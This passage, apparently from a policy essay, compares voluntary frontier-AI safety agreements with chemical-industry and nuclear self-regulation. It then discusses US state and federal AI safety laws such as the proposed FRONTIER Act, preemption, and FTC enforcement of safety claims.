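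In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used ten years of the toxic emissions reports that US factories have had to file with the government since 1987, covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry.

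Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than other firms relative to those peers. King and Lenox then made the kind of comparison that researchers would need for AI agreements, looking at how members and non-members changed once the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by 10.8 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only 1.7. The estimated effect of membership was therefore

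1.7 − 10.8 = −9.1 points

Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the period, so a member of Responsible Care could have truthfully reported great progress. The program would have looked like a success without the comparison between members and non-members.

None of the study's tests showed that members improved faster than their peers, which was the programme's purpose. But the study doesn't prove that the programme made members worse. Their slower progress was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, or the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. The study didn't measure accidents or workers' safety.

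King and Lenox suspect that Responsible Care helped companies hide poor performance. When every company belongs to the same programme, outsiders find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones. Poor performers then have a reason to join but little reason to improve. The same problem could arise when people judge AI developers by which agreements they have signed.

The chemical industry later tightened the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. If so, independent measurement helped bring about improvements that ten years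 of membership had not.

### Nuclear operators who depend on each other

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced plant operators to inspect every US plant. If inspectors find a large enough performance gap, they document it and its causes, then work with the plant until it closes the gap, INPO's Jeff Place explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. INPO also reports on accidents and near misses so that other plants can avoid repeating them.

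Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. But INPO had help from the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC did its own inspection and ordered the plant to shut down.

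Insurance gave the companies another reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all US nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident at any one plant. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that this effectively made them each other's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. One reader of the blog recalls that INPO had a couple of chief executives fired by threatening to withdraw its certification, and that other companies' boards supported the threats. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the boards would have had a financial reason to support them.

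Peer inspection in the nuclear industry evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will be open about its mistakes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Coverup of 2023 Quad Cities Accident Confirms Independent Nuclear Power Oversight Needed*, staff at an Illinois plant failed to record accurately how close a reactor had come to a meltdown, and the owner gave no public notice for nearly two years. The organisation campaigns for stricter oversight, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission confirmed six violations.

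A company has a financial reason to help police a competitor if

q × (S − G) > c

Here q is how much inspections would lower the chance of a disaster at the competitor, S is what the disaster would cost the company, G is what the company would gain by taking the competitor's customers, and c is the company's share of the cost of inspections. Suppose inspections lower the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would cost each of the other companies $2 billion. An electricity company that serves a fixed area would gain no customers, so inspections are worth $20 million a year to it. They are worth only $5 million a year to an AI developer that would gain $1.5 billion in new business. If each company's share of the cost is $10 million, only the electricity company has a reason to pay.

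| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 130 to 160 | Fewer | Six signed the Accord |
| Competition | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited by regulation | Intense |
| Who checks | The company itself | Experienced plant operators | Auditors whom the company hires |
| What outsiders can measure | Toxic emissions | Reactor performance, which the NRC tracks | Mostly what companies choose to disclose |
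| What one accident costs the others | Reputation | Reputation and a share of the damages | Reputation, and perhaps new restrictions |
| Penalty for a poor performer | Expulsion, which was never used | Trouble with insurers or the regulator | Bad publicity, and occasionally a government order |

AI developers are most like the nuclear industry in being few enough to notice when one of them does less than the rest. The biggest difference is that AI developers compete much harder. A developer that pauses to fix a safety problem can lose customers to a better model released the next week, whereas a nuclear plant that shuts down for repairs doesn't face that risk.

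Expert inspection would be possible but awkward, because the people who best understand Heron's training are employed by its competitors and would see trade secrets. Musk's suggestion that labs test each other's models before release avoids some of this exposure, because a tester can learn a good deal about a model without seeing how the developer trained it. Measurement is a bigger problem. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI has no equivalent of the emissions reports.

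Governments could act as the missing regulator. The EU can already fine developers, and the US government has suspended a model, though without settled rules for doing so. In 2010, after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, a US commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling that would pass its evaluations to insurers and regulators. The commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted the new body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). Unless it gets similar backing, the standards authority planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will look more like Responsible Care than INPO.

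### From promises to state laws

The White House commitments of July 2023 were weaker than they first appeared. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then available, according to *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The companies had already promised to test their models. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 legally required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither issuing nor revoking it required a vote in Congress.

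The states went further. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish. All developers covered by the law must publicly describe new frontier models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets a maximum fine of $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315, in 2026.

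Another California bill, SB 813, proposed a different way to turn a voluntary practice into law. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. This would have given companies a reason to accept outside checks without requiring them to. The danger is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier.

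### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act. The table compares voluntary promises with California's law and with the bill as described in the July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

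| Practice | Where companies promised it | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | Duty for large developers | Duty for large developers, with federal minimum requirements |
| Describe new models publicly | White House, 2023 | Duty | Duty |
| Report serious incidents | Only weakly | Duty | Duty |
| Let outsiders check | White House, 2023; the Accord, 2026 | No duty | Yearly audit for large developers; continuing assessment for the largest |
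| Hold back a dangerous model | Seoul, at each company's own threshold | Only if the company's framework requires it | The government can suspend the model |
| Report on bias | White House, 2023 | No duty | No duty |

Heron's developer would belong to the bill's highest tier if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. It would then have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which could see its unredacted records at any time. If the organization decided that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

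The secretary could then suspend Heron's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew a full order only with new findings. Ignoring such an order could cost the company $10 million per violation per day. The bill would combine an informed outsider with a regulator, as the nuclear industry did. But the company would choose and presumably pay the verification organization, so under the bill a federal watchdog would also report every year on whether these organizations are independent of the industry.

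The bill would not remove the disagreement about risk. Verifiers would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In money terms, the model would pass if

B > p × H

where B is the benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and H is the harm it would do. If Heron would bring benefits of $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, Heron passes when p is below 0.5%. A verifier who thinks the chance is 0.1% would approve it, and one who thinks it is 25% would not. The law would settle who makes this judgement, but not how to make it.

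The bill also does little for A, who feared discrimination most. In 2023, companies promised to report on their models' fairness and bias, but the bill covers only catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. A would have to rely on existing civil rights law.

Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan instead released a summary of a rewritten version. The current Congress ends in early January, so if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but that their plans for AI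 are still unclear.

The rewrite concerns preemption, which is when a federal law overrides state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic risk reporting, outside audits and incident reports. The November version would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, Heron's developer might have 15 days everywhere under the July version, but New York could still require a report within 72 hours under the November version.

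A weak federal law that preempts state laws could leave people with less protection than no federal law at all. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports opposing arguments from a debate on 1 December. Matt Schruers of the industry group CCIA wanted one national standard because conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

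### Do promises prepare the law or displace it?

Safety frameworks are the best example of a promise that prepared the way for a law. California made them mandatory within about two years of METR's proposal, and the FRONTIER Act would add minimum requirements. Legislators could see what a framework looked like before they required one. Voluntary texts had also promoted disclosure and outside auditing for three years. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both measures already had support from developers and safety advocates, so Congress could move quickly on them.

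The claim that voluntary agreements displace laws fits the federal record better. More than three years after the first White House commitments, Congress has not replaced them with legislation. But Congress is slow to legislate on many subjects, and the clearest attempts to stop AI laws did not depend on voluntary agreements. In December 2025, for example, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

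Two months later, the White House opposed a Utah bill by Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Both actions came before the Accord, so the administration did not need the Accord as a reason to oppose regulation.

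The Accord also did not stop work on the FRONTIER Act, since Trahan's more state-friendly rewrite appeared seven weeks later. Seven weeks is too short a time to learn much. Trump has praised the Accord as self-policing, and if his officials cite it against particular bills in 2027, there will be stronger evidence that it displaces legislation.

Voluntary agreements seem to have influenced the content of laws more than their timing. Bullock dates the Trump administration's change of attitude towards AI risks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. If he is right, a new danger influenced officials more than any agreement had. When officials needed rules, the companies' frameworks were the obvious source, including the parts that suited the companies.

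### Contracts, insurance, investors and consumer law

Even without a new AI law, a company can also face penalties for breaking a promise. A government that buys AI from Heron's developer could make following a protocol a condition of the contract. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to do this. But governments can also use money to weaken protection. Trump's December order made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds.

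Insurers could charge more to cover a company that refuses audits, or decline to cover it. This would put less pressure on AI developers than it does on nuclear operators, unless AI developers also had to carry insurance or pay for each other's accidents. Investors may be able to sue a company that falsely tells them it follows a safety agreement, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to check that it does.

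Consumer protection law is the most immediate way to enforce a voluntary agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted in 2023 that breaking a public AI commitment might count as one. Trump called the Accord "morally" binding, but if a company advertises its compliance, that promise could have legal force too.

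CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the Accord. In October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, a day after eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing material. Comparing the marketing with the documents could show whether the companies described their safety accurately.

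Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The agency's wider position is also mixed, since in July it had proposed a policy under which federal rules could override state AI laws such as Colorado's.

Deception law works best on specific promises. If Heron's developer says that outsiders tested the model for four weeks when they had only two, the FTC has a clear false statement to pursue. A statement that the developer "takes testing seriously" gives the FTC almost nothing to disprove. A company that fears the FTC may therefore make vaguer promises, or none. The FTC can also act against unfair practices where a company has promised nothing, but it would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers,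 and experts disagree about how likely many of AI's harms are.
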